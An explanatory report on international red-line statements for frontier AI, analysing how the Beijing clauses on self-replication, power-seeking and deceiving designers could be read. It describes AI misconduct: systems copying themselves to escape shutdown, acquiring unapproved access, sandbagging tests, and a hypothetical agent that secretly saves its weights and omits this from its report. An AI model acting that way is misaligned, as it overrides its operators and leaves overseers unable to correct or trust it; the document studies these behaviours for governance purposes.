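# International Red-Line Statements on AI Self-Replication, Power-Seeking and Deception

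## What is an AI red line, and what would a shared safety core be?

An AI red line is a limit that applies regardless of the benefit of crossing it. Some restrict what people may do with AI, and others restrict what an AI system itself may do. Since 2023, scientists from China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere have signed joint statements listing red lines for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

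The two best-known statements are IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or the Beijing statement, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Chinese and Western scientists issued the Beijing statement in March 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in 2023. It lists five things that no AI system should do: copy or improve itself without human approval, gain undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks, or mislead its makers and regulators about any of these. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and more than 300 prominent people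 and 90 organisations have signed it.

### Principles, thresholds and treaty obligations

The term "AI red line" has no settled definition, as Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which put questions about red lines to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. Most definitions involve an absolute limit. The Global Call's organisers, for example, describe red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines ban those weapons outright, whereas most safety regulation requires people to reduce a risk to a tolerable level.

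Self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself on another computer, shows how a red line differs from other kinds of rule. A principle on the subject might read "AI should remain under human control". This states a value, which a company can profess regardless of what it builds. Nearly all countries and organisations now endorse some set of AI principles, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. But participants in the discussions behind the report noted that principles remain aspirations until someone turns them into tests and safeguards.

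A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which extra safeguards or a halt become due. For example, a developer might decide that once a model passes a given share of tests on the skills needed to copy itself, the company must guard the model's files more closely and watch its network traffic. Development can continue once those measures are in place. Safeguards don't permit development to continue past a red line, which Schuett and colleagues define by capabilities that are unacceptable "regardless of any mitigations". On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), their respondents gave an average score of 0.93 to the idea that red lines should decide whether development pauses, and 0.50 to the same idea for capability thresholds. The respondents could see the definitions, so the wording may explain part of that gap.

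People often blur the distinction between red lines and capability thresholds. The Global Call's organisers, for example, count the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul as existing red lines. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Under the definition that Schuett and colleagues use, that qualification makes the pledge a promise about capability thresholds.

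A treaty obligation differs again because it binds the states that join the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text, requires each party in its first article not to develop superintelligence, to prevent others from developing it within the party's borders, and to carry out the agreement's arrangements for verifying that other parties comply. Good treaty language is also narrow. The ban on blinding laser weapons covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with corrective lenses. A comparable clause on self-replication would have to settle what counts as a copy, whose permission matters and who inspects. Until states accept such a clause, a red line has only the moral and political weight that its supporters can give it.

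### Behaviour red lines and use red lines

In March 2025 the World Economic Forum published *AI red lines*, by nine members of one of its councils, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. *AI red lines* sorts the prohibitions into two kinds. A use red line prohibits something people do with AI, such as mass surveillance of public places. A behaviour red line prohibits something an AI system itself does, such as copying itself without permission, and it applies whether or not a person asked for the act.

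The same harm can call for both a use red line and a behaviour red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, uses surveillance as an example. A use red line forbids a police force or a company from using AI to watch the public, even though the system is technically able to. A behaviour red line requires the system not to track the neighbours' movements, even when its owner asks it to keep the house safe.

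The two kinds need different enforcement. Russell and his co-authors expect use red lines to work like most laws on human conduct, through penalties after a violation. For behaviour red lines they add duties that apply before release: design requirements, certification, and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given purpose). Most existing rules concern use, at least outside the two countries that build most frontier systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. The paper concludes that enforcement in those places has to wait until harm has happened.

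The World Economic Forum article proposes three properties for a workable red line:

- Clarity: the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable.
- Obvious unacceptability: a violation does severe harm and plainly offends against what society accepts.
- Universality: the line applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

Russell and his co-authors then drew up nine candidate behaviour red lines and admitted that several fall short. Help with weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because whether advice is effective depends on the asker's knowledge and intentions. Defamation law differs from country to country, as do the groups that discrimination law protects. Self-replication was not among their doubtful cases. They also wanted red lines to be demanding, because a line that a developer could satisfy with a simple output filter would do little to improve safety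 engineering.

### Self-replication, power-seeking and deception

Self-replication, power-seeking and deception are the behaviours in the Beijing statement most directly related to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

An AI model is a set of files, and anyone who can copy them to a sufficiently powerful computer and start the software has a second working system. Self-replication becomes a worry when a system does this by itself. It would have to get hold of its own files, gain access to another machine, install itself there and start running. Shutting down the original would then achieve little, because the copy would keep running, perhaps on a computer that its developer could not find or reach. Russell and his co-authors see the greatest danger where a system also evades attempts to shut it down. The Beijing signers put self-improvement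 in the same clause as self-replication, including cases where a system builds another that is at least as capable as itself. If each new system goes on to build a better one, the process becomes recursive self-improvement, and people might have little time to check each step.

Power-seeking means that an AI system acquires resources, access or influence beyond what its task and its operators allow. For example, an AI agent told to finish a calculation quickly might give itself administrator rights on a company's network to speed up the work. A capable system could seek power during ordinary work even if nobody designed it to, because more computing capacity, money or access helps with almost any goal. Each gain would make the system harder to correct.

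Power-seeking is hard to define because it is unclear where legitimate effort ends. *AI governance through global red lines* asks whether giving a persuasive answer counts, or looking for faster hardware to fulfill a harmless request. It considers defining power-seeking as any action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This definition would be easier to test than a ban on "undue" influence, but it would also cover an agent that installs useful software with its user's permission. The article rates self-replication as easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

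In the broad sense, an AI system deceives when it causes people to hold false beliefs. Passing itself off as human is one example, and impersonation appears on the World Economic Forum list. The Beijing signers used a much narrower definition that covers only false beliefs about whether a system would or could cross the other red lines. They singled this out because developers and regulators learn what a system can do mainly by testing it. If a system performs badly on purpose in a test of hacking skill, or behaves well only when it detects an examiner, the results mislead the people who must decide whether to release it. If such deception succeeded, no one could confirm that the system complied with any other red line on the list.

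### Track II dialogue

The Beijing statement came out of a Track II dialogue, in which private experts from rival states talk without speaking for their governments. The United States Institute of Peace's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* contrasts such dialogues with Track I diplomacy, in which political and military leaders hold formal talks to reach ceasefires, treaties and other agreements. Researchers at Princeton University, drawing on Joseph Montville's work, add that Track II involves no "formal negotiation or bargaining for advantage". Its purpose is to explore solutions that officials might later adopt and to prepare public opinion for them.

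The United States and China hold Track II dialogues on many subjects. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came from the eighth round of one such series. Former officials, academics, think-tank staff and business people met in Beijing for four days in October 2025 and spoke off the record. This privacy lets participants try out a concession without committing anyone to it, and lets a government listen without having to reply.

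Such statements bind nobody, because the scientists who sign them have no power to commit their countries. No parliament ratifies the text, no inspector checks compliance, and a signer who changes their mind breaks no law. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the Beijing meeting from the organisers' side. The scientists there met Chinese officials on the second day, so their ideas had a route into government, but the enforcement measures in their statement, such as the registration of large AI models, are only requests to governments. The IDAIS meetings have continued on the same non-binding basis, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reports that a fifth session produced a London Declaration.

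The Global Call is an open appeal, but it has no more legal force than the statements that came out of closed dialogues. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, but OpenAI is not listed among the signatory organisations.

### The shared safety core and four tests for it

These statements have encouraged the claim that there may be a shared safety core, a small set of AI safety prohibitions that people accept even when their political and moral values conflict. When the Global Call appeared, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety, said that nations that cannot agree on what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do", as quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). His campaign's website calls red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Silicon UK reported that the Oxford philosopher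 Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there on safety and red lines.

The case for the hypothesis rests on self-interest. An AI system that escapes its developers' control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to that country's rivals, so each side has a reason to want the prohibition, whatever it thinks of the other's form of government. The two sides don't need to have the same reasons. The campaigners cite the Cold War, when hostile states negotiated treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons.

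One of the World Economic Forum's criteria for a workable red line is that almost everyone already finds the behaviour unacceptable. Agreement on a list chosen this way is unsurprising, and may be weak evidence of how people would judge harder cases. Segerie's own centre treats the question as unsettled, and its research agenda, *AI Red Lines*, includes identifying the red lines on which geopolitical rivals can agree among its open projects. Four tests would help to settle the question.

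Signers of a red-line statement may not mean the same thing by "red line", because the term is used loosely. Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, has used it for risks that the international community may find intolerable. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) uses it for prohibitions on systems and uses that threaten human rights, and Schuett and colleagues use it for capabilities. A fair test would be to ask the signers separately about a doubtful case, such as whether an agent crosses the line if it starts a second copy of itself on its operator's own servers to finish a job sooner. If their answers differed, they would have agreed on the wording but on little else.

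People who draft a text together tend to converge, and organisers choose whom to invite, so a jointly written list of red lines doesn't show that separate groups in each country would arrive at the same one. The Global Call's organisers report that the same six areas of unacceptable risk came up independently at each of six workshops, one of which, described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), gathered 76 experts from 16 countries. This is some evidence of independent agreement, though the same campaign convened the workshops. Stronger evidence would come from groups that had no contact with one another, including officials, engineers and members of the public who take no interest in AI safety campaigns.

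Whether governments and companies have adopted the shared core depends more on the content and force of their rules than on what the rules are called. A government that bans certain uses of AI but no behaviours has adopted a different list. A company might publish a limit that it can rewrite whenever it likes. The French centre's agenda describes many companies' red lines as weak or vague, which makes them easy to reinterpret when the next model arrives.

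One test of a red line is whether a developer keeps it when doing so hurts its business. A promise never to release a self-replicating system is easy to keep while no system can replicate. Later, keeping it can mean losing revenue, delaying a product or falling behind a rival. Red lines on use have already faced this kind of test. By the Global Call's account, in early 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War and refused to drop terms that barred the use of its systems for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The equivalent for a red line on behaviour would be a developer withdrawing its best system because the system had begun to copy itself, knowing that a competitor in another country would keep its own running.

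## How did scientists from rival countries come to sign common red lines?

The Beijing statement came out of the International Dialogue on AI Safety, a series of meetings that four computer scientists started in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Four more meetings had followed by the middle of 2026, and each produced a joint statement. The two Tsinghua scientists already had ties to American institutions. Yao, who like Bengio has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, taught at Princeton before he returned to China. Zhang spent years at Microsoft before he became president of the Chinese search company Baidu.

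An organisation called the Safe AI Forum runs the series. Its founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, helped the research group FAR.AI prepare the first meeting, then ran the Forum as a project inside FAR.AI. The Forum became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. It has usually co-hosted the meetings with another institution.

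| Meeting | Organisers and partners | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | FAR.AI, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | A joint approach to safety research and regulation |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum | Deception and loss of control |
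| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

### Oxford and Beijing

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. CHAI, the Berkeley centre that helped to organise it, gives that location in its release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* instead places the meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its own AI safety summit that November.

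Among the conveners quoted in that release, Zhang wanted governments and developers to invest heavily in safety research. Bengio asked developers to show that their approach was safe before training and deploying a system, and Russell added that "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The Oxford statement also recommended red lines that, if crossed, would require immediately shutting down a system and all its copies, but it did not say where the lines should lie.

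The scientists drew up the list of red lines at the Beijing meeting, held at the Aman Summer Palace hotel with the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) as the Forum's partner. BAAI is a research laboratory supported by the city government and the Chinese science ministry. Participants included its founding chairman, HongJiang Zhang, its current chairman, Huang Tiejun, and two governance scholars, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto. They spent the first day comparing research agendas and possible regulations, and had a text by the end of it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* reports 24 signatories.

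On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to company heads, among them Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI developer 01.AI. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, says that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though the organisers had an interest in reporting a warm reception. The Financial Times interpreted the officials' presence as a signal of "tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes", in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*. The Chinese authorities did at least allow a prominent meeting on catastrophic AI risk in the capital.

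Ord found "remarkable agreement" at the meeting, and Bengio called it an "extraordinary opportunity" to bring Chinese and Western experts together on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Both men already took the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously, and in these remarks neither mentioned anything on which the two sides differed.

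It is also unclear who attended the Beijing meeting in person. The organisers list Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist and Turing Award winner, among those there. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, says that his trip to Shanghai appears to have been his first to China, so he probably joined the Beijing meeting remotely or signed afterwards.

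### Venice and Shanghai

Six months after Beijing, the group met for three days in Venice, in a building owned by the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) lists all four conveners as present. FAR.AI's list of signatories, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, shows that Hinton signed again. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the scientists drafted their statement in the first half of the event, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined one of the sessions.

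IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) mostly proposes institutions and safety checks. It calls for developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in" Beijing. It also says that scientists need to build further consensus on risks and red lines, so the signers did not regard the list as settled.

Zhang, a founder of the IDAIS series, said at Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a "critical and credible source of references" for policy and regulation. He did not name a rule that had changed because of the statements.

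The fourth meeting ended the day before the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai backed by China's central government. Concordia AI, whose chief executive took part and signed, lists many of the signatories. Those from China included Yao, Xue, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun. Those from Canada included Hinton and Bengio. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States and advises Elon Musk's company xAI, also signed.

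Their statement, the Shanghai Consensus, centres on deception. It warns that, on growing evidence, the advanced AI systems of the future "may deceive humans and escape our control", and it makes three demands:

- Developers of frontier AI should give assurances that their systems are safe.
- There should be commitments to global red lines that concern the behaviour of AI systems and that others can verify.
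- Investment should go to research on systems that are safe by design, so that safety doesn't depend on correcting a finished system.

The Beijing signers had written about red lines as something to prepare for, and wanted tests in place "prior to there being a meaningful risk" that a system would cross one. Sixteen months later, the Shanghai signers wrote that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The claim about propensity is the more serious one, because a system that can undermine these efforts but does not tend to might never cause trouble.

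The Shanghai text also gives deception a larger role. The Beijing statement had a narrow clause on deception at the end of its list, while the Shanghai warning links deception directly to escape from human control. The Shanghai demand for red lines is narrower in one respect, because it concerns behaviour, while the Beijing list also covers AI systems helping people design weapons. Concordia AI judges that much of the content echoes the earlier statements and that the main change is greater urgency. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* calls the Shanghai Consensus the first global call to keep AI systems under human control, but this overstates its novelty, since the Beijing statement had already warned of loss of control and asked for international coordination to prevent it.

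Some of the scientists also met senior politicians that week. On 24 July, during the dialogue, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party Secretary and a member of the 24-person Politburo, along with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Microsoft adviser Craig Mundie. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and spoke of building a robust governance framework. During the conference, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised frontier risks such as loss of control in both conversations, but the official summaries do not specify which risks were discussed. In those summaries, Chinese leaders endorse safety in general terms but do not endorse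 the scientists' red lines.

### The turn to misuse in London

In April 2026 the four founders met again, at the Royal Society in London. The declaration they signed with other participants focuses on how people might misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in Chinese and English. The signatories predict that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse will follow more slowly. They mention loss of control only near the end, among broader future risks.

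The signers of the London text ask governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds for cyberattack skills, but the text does not use the phrase "red line". A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its release might be delayed. The signers want the thresholds written into a legal compact because they do not think voluntary commitments are enough. However, the delays "are not necessarily permanent" and give developers time to repair weaknesses, so even binding thresholds would fall short of a red line. The Beijing signers had promised to extend their list at later meetings, but neither the Venice text nor the London text adds a prohibition to it.

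The obvious reason for the change of subject is that the signers thought serious cyber damage was likely within months. The change may also have made agreement easier, because criminals and terrorists threaten both the United States and China, and neither government has to accept limits on its own agencies to oppose them. The declaration names the two countries as having a particular responsibility to coordinate, and its definition of non-state actors excludes government hackers.

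### The Pugwash precedent

The organisers took their model for this diplomacy from the Cold War. The Beijing statement credits "international scientific and governmental coordination" in those years with helping to avert a thermonuclear catastrophe. Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine, compared IDAIS with the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs.

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto that warned of the consequences of nuclear war and urged scientists to meet and assess the danger. Two years later 22 scientists met to do this in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. They came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and attended as individuals. The conferences continued through the worst periods of the Cold War. In 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who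 had helped found them.

Pugwash gave American and Soviet scientists a place to work through technical questions that their governments were disputing in public, such as how to detect nuclear tests from a distance. In 1962 scientists from both sides proposed sealed automatic earthquake recorders, which could monitor for underground explosions without a large force of foreign inspectors. Pugwash discussions also helped spread the argument that missile defences would encourage each side to build more missiles. Pugwash usually gets some of the credit for the 1972 treaty in which the two governments limited such defences, and for the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

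It is hard to establish how much credit Pugwash deserves, because American and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to negotiate, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had just frightened them. Pugwash helped governments reach agreements they were already inclined to make, but it did not stop the arms race. Governments could not agree on how many inspections a full test ban would need, so the 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, and both superpowers continued it. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from a few thousand at the time of the first Pugwash conference to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s.

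Self-interest also explains part of the nuclear record. The states that already had the bomb gained from a treaty that kept others from getting it. By that reasoning, rivals should find it easier to agree on AI measures that restrain third parties, such as the London proposals against terrorists and criminals, than on limits to their own most advanced systems. The AI scientists' task is harder than their predecessors' in one respect, because the Beijing signers were asking for limits on systems that did not yet exist, while everyone at Pugwash in 1957 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. The Shanghai claim about existing systems, if it is right, narrows that difference.

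### What the meetings left out

Of these statements, the Venice statement limits its scope most clearly. It asks states to treat AI safety as an area of academic and technical cooperation that is "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". The signers asked for this separation without trying to settle who should lead in AI or whether the competition was legitimate.

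The Beijing, Venice and London texts also omit, without comment, American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, state surveillance, censorship and the use of AI in conventional warfare. On military matters, the Beijing list prohibits AI systems from helping with weapons of mass destruction and from carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, but it does not cover cyberattacks that a government plans and its officers direct with AI assistance. The most likely reason for these omissions is that the subjects would have divided the participants or caused trouble for the Chinese scientists at home. But no statement gives that reason, and participants may have discussed any of these subjects in private.

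Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has argued that governments should not treat every question of AI governance as a matter of technological containment or ideological competition. In an article for the center about the wider set of Track II talks between Chinese and American experts, she describes AI safety as one of the few areas where the two countries still have constructive contact, now that many traditional channels have weakened. She says the talks seldom make headlines and are useful because they reduce miscalculation.

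### Strain on scientific exchange in 2026

Ordinary scientific contact became harder in 2026. Chinese science societies protested against rules at NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences, that excluded some scholars under sanctions. Researchers from the two countries learn about each other's work and find collaborators at such conferences.

The invitation-only dialogues continued in 2026. Tsinghua University reported that Heide led a Safe AI Forum delegation to Yao's college there in March for a joint seminar on AI safety. The London meeting followed in April. These events involve a few senior people, several of whom have known one another for years. The Beijing statement had asked for much more, including visiting-researcher programmes and a stronger international network of safety researchers. Such programmes would have to recruit younger scientists, who are more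 likely to meet foreign colleagues at a conference such as NeurIPS than at a private dialogue.

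## What do the 2024 clauses on self-replication, power-seeking and deception forbid?

The Beijing signers put their red lines into five short clauses, which IDAIS published with hardly any definitions. Under these clauses, an AI system must not:

- be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance";
- "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence";
- "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or to violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons;
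- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The signers called the list "non-exhaustive". They also asked for methods of testing each red line, so they did not expect an inspector to apply the wording as it stood. The wording still matters because IDAIS relied on it at Venice, and any domestic authority that assessed developers against the list would have to decide what each phrase covers.

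The clauses on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is able to do, while the power clause limits the actions it takes and the weapons clause limits the help it gives people. The organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, omits this distinction and describes a ban on developing systems that "can autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". A system that could seek power but never does so would comply with the statement, but developing it would be banned under the organisers' summary.

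### Copying and improving

The replication clause contains the words "able to", so a system can breach it without ever copying itself. A system's ability to copy itself depends partly on skill, such as knowing how to rent a server and install software there, and partly on having access to its own files, a network connection, and money or passwords.

A developer could comply by withholding the means to replicate, keeping the model's weights where the model cannot read them. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they make up most of a model's files. Removing the skill instead would make the model less useful to programmers, because much the same skill makes it useful to them. But withholding the weights depends on the developer's security, and the protection ends if the developer publishes them for anyone to download. If skill alone breaches the clause, nobody could publish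 the weights of a model that knows how to set up a copy of itself. The signers wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", but they did not say whether the replication clause rules out open publication.

A limit on ability is also hard to check. When a system fails to copy itself in a test, the tester may not know whether it could not do so, did not try, or would have succeeded with better tools. The "improve" half of the clause has the same problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure.

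The clause allows an AI system to copy or improve itself with "explicit human approval and assistance". But a system that can copy itself with permission can usually do so without it. The clause therefore makes most sense if a barrier leaves the system unable to copy itself until a person acts, for example by entering a key that unlocks the stored weights. The word "assistance" may refer to a step of this kind.

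The phrase also has two grammatical readings. On the strict reading, a system breaches the clause unless a person both approves the copy and helps to make it. On the loose reading, either approval or help is enough. The two readings lead to different results whenever a person approves copying in advance and then leaves the system to do it alone, which companies that use AI agents have good reason to do.

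The signers did not say whose approval counts. It could be the approval of the developer, the company running the system, an individual user or a regulator. Under a literal reading, even the approval of a thief who steals a model and helps it spread would count, since the thief is a human who explicitly approves. The World Economic Forum later listed "unauthorized self-replication" as a red line, which excludes the thief but does not settle which of the others has the authority to approve. The Beijing signers also did not say whether "explicit" approval must name a particular copy or whether a general permission is enough.

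The self-replication clause covers exact copies and also "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so it would apply if a developer had one model train a different model that is just as good. It does not cover creating a much weaker system. It is less clear whether a second running instance of a model is a copy. An agent that starts a helper often opens another session with a model already running on a central server, without moving any files. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes subagents started by other agents in the company's count of agents running at once. If each subagent were a copy, a routine way of organising office work would be close to a red line.

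"Improve" is even vaguer. Training a better successor clearly counts, but an agent that rewrites its own instructions, keeps notes on its past mistakes or installs a better search tool has also improved itself in some sense. The signers' sentence about new AI systems suggests that they meant larger changes, such as training a successor.

### Gaining power

The power clause concerns a system's actions, so evidence of a breach would come mainly from records of what the system did. But the signers wanted developers to show convincingly beforehand that their systems would not cross the lines, and suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Developers cannot prove that a system will obey the power clause while "unduly" is undefined, because a proof needs an exact statement of what it is meant to prove.

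At least four standards could give the word a meaning:

- permission: an increase is undue if the operator did not allow it;
- need: an increase is undue if the task did not require it;
- law: an increase is undue if it is illegal;
- effect: an increase is undue if it leaves the system with more influence than any AI system ought to have.

These standards can conflict. Suppose an investment firm tells a trading agent to build up a large position in a country's electricity market, and the agent does so. The firm permitted the purchases, the task required them and no law forbade them, but a regulator who applied the fourth standard might still conclude that the agent had gained undue influence over the electricity supply. Unlike the replication clause, the power clause has no exception for human approval, so a strict reader could conclude that no operator's consent makes an excessive gain acceptable.

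Governments that disagree about how far the state should control markets or public debate could all accept the power clause and then apply different standards. The other unclear words in the statement mostly raise technical questions, such as how to test a skill, but applying "unduly" requires a view about who should have power. The power clause is therefore the weakest of the three as evidence of a shared safety core.

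The clause prohibits actions "to" increase power, which may mean actions taken for that purpose or any actions with that result. An agent that accidentally gains administrator rights through a software fault breaches the clause only on the second reading. The word "its" also limits the clause to the system's own power. If an AI system helped a general seize a government, the clause would not apply unless the system's own influence also grew.

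### Misleading designers and regulators

The deception clause does not cover lies to customers or the public. It applies only to misunderstandings about the system's own behaviour, so it excludes a system that hides what another AI system is doing. It also excludes a system that hides only its ability to deceive, because the misunderstanding must concern one of the "preceding" red lines.

The clause is broad in another respect, because it requires only that a system be able to cause a misunderstanding and does not mention intention. A system that holds back when it recognises a test would meet the description. A system that behaves differently under test conditions, without anything resembling a plan, might also meet it. Regulators therefore do not have to decide whether a machine can intend to deceive.

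The word "consistently" is hard to interpret. Suppose a system hides a dangerous skill in 90 per cent of tests, and each test is independent. A developer who runs one test will probably be misled, but one who runs twenty has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing the skill at least once. If the system hid the skill in 99 per cent of tests, it would have about an 82 per cent chance of hiding it in all twenty.

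Whether a system can "consistently" mislead its developer thus depends on how many tests the developer runs and whether one bad result is enough to change the developer's mind. Real tests are unlikely to be independent, because a system that recognises one test will probably recognise others built the same way. Running more tests of the same design would then help less than running independent ones.

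### One agent under the three clauses

A delivery company, for example, might download a model with public weights and run it as an agent on rented cloud servers. The managers give it a monthly cloud budget and written permission to start more copies of itself when the workload is heavy. On a busy night, the agent starts ten copies, saves its own weights to a server that nobody at the company has approved, and asks the managers for access to the company's whole network. In the morning, it sends them a report that lists the ten copies but leaves out the saved weights.

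In the table, a strict reader treats a doubtful case as a breach, and a loose reader allows whatever the words do not clearly forbid. The first row covers the agent's situation before it acts.

| Situation or act | Clause | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can read its own weights and use the internet | Replication | Breach: it is able to copy itself unaided | No breach: it has copied nothing |
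| It starts ten copies under the standing permission | Replication | Breach: nobody approved these ten or helped to start them | No breach: the managers approved copying in advance |
| It starts ten copies under the standing permission | Power | Breach if the work needed fewer | No breach: the copies were within its budget |
| It saves its weights to an unapproved server | Replication | Breach | Breach |
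| It saves its weights to an unapproved server | Power | Breach: it now has a base outside the company's control | No breach: a stored file gives it no influence |
| It asks for access to the whole network | Power | Breach if deliveries don't require it | No breach: the managers can refuse |
| It leaves the saved weights out of its report | Deception | Breach: it hid its readiness to copy itself | No breach: one omission, made to managers |

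The two readers agree on one row out of seven, the saved weights, because nobody approved that copy or helped with it and the signers expressly included exact copies. The clause does not require the copy to be running, so it would not matter if the file were a backup that does nothing until someone runs it.

On the strict reading, the company was in breach as soon as it gave the agent access to its own weights and an internet connection. Storing the weights where the agent could not reach them would have prevented both the breach and the unapproved copy. On the loose reading, the company has no reason to act until the weights have already left.

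The omission from the report is the hardest case. A loose reader can excuse it because the managers neither designed the model nor regulate it, because a single omission is not consistent deception, and because the report concerned something the agent had done, while the clause concerns what it is likely or able to do. A strict reader can answer that the managers designed the agent when they set up its tools and permissions, that an agent able to omit the file once could omit it every morning, and that people who don't know about one copy will underestimate the chance of another.

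The strict reader's most convincing point is about the past act, since people judge what a system is likely to do largely from what it has done. The point about the managers is weaker, because the signers named designers and regulators and could easily have added the people who run a system. If the loose reader is right that the deception clause leaves managers out, a system could deceive a company about an escaped copy of the company's own agent without breaching the clause.

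### AI doing AI research in 2026

When the signers wrote "improve itself", AI systems could do little AI research without close direction. By autumn 2026, the two laboratories that had published figures on this were describing systems much closer to what the clause forbids.

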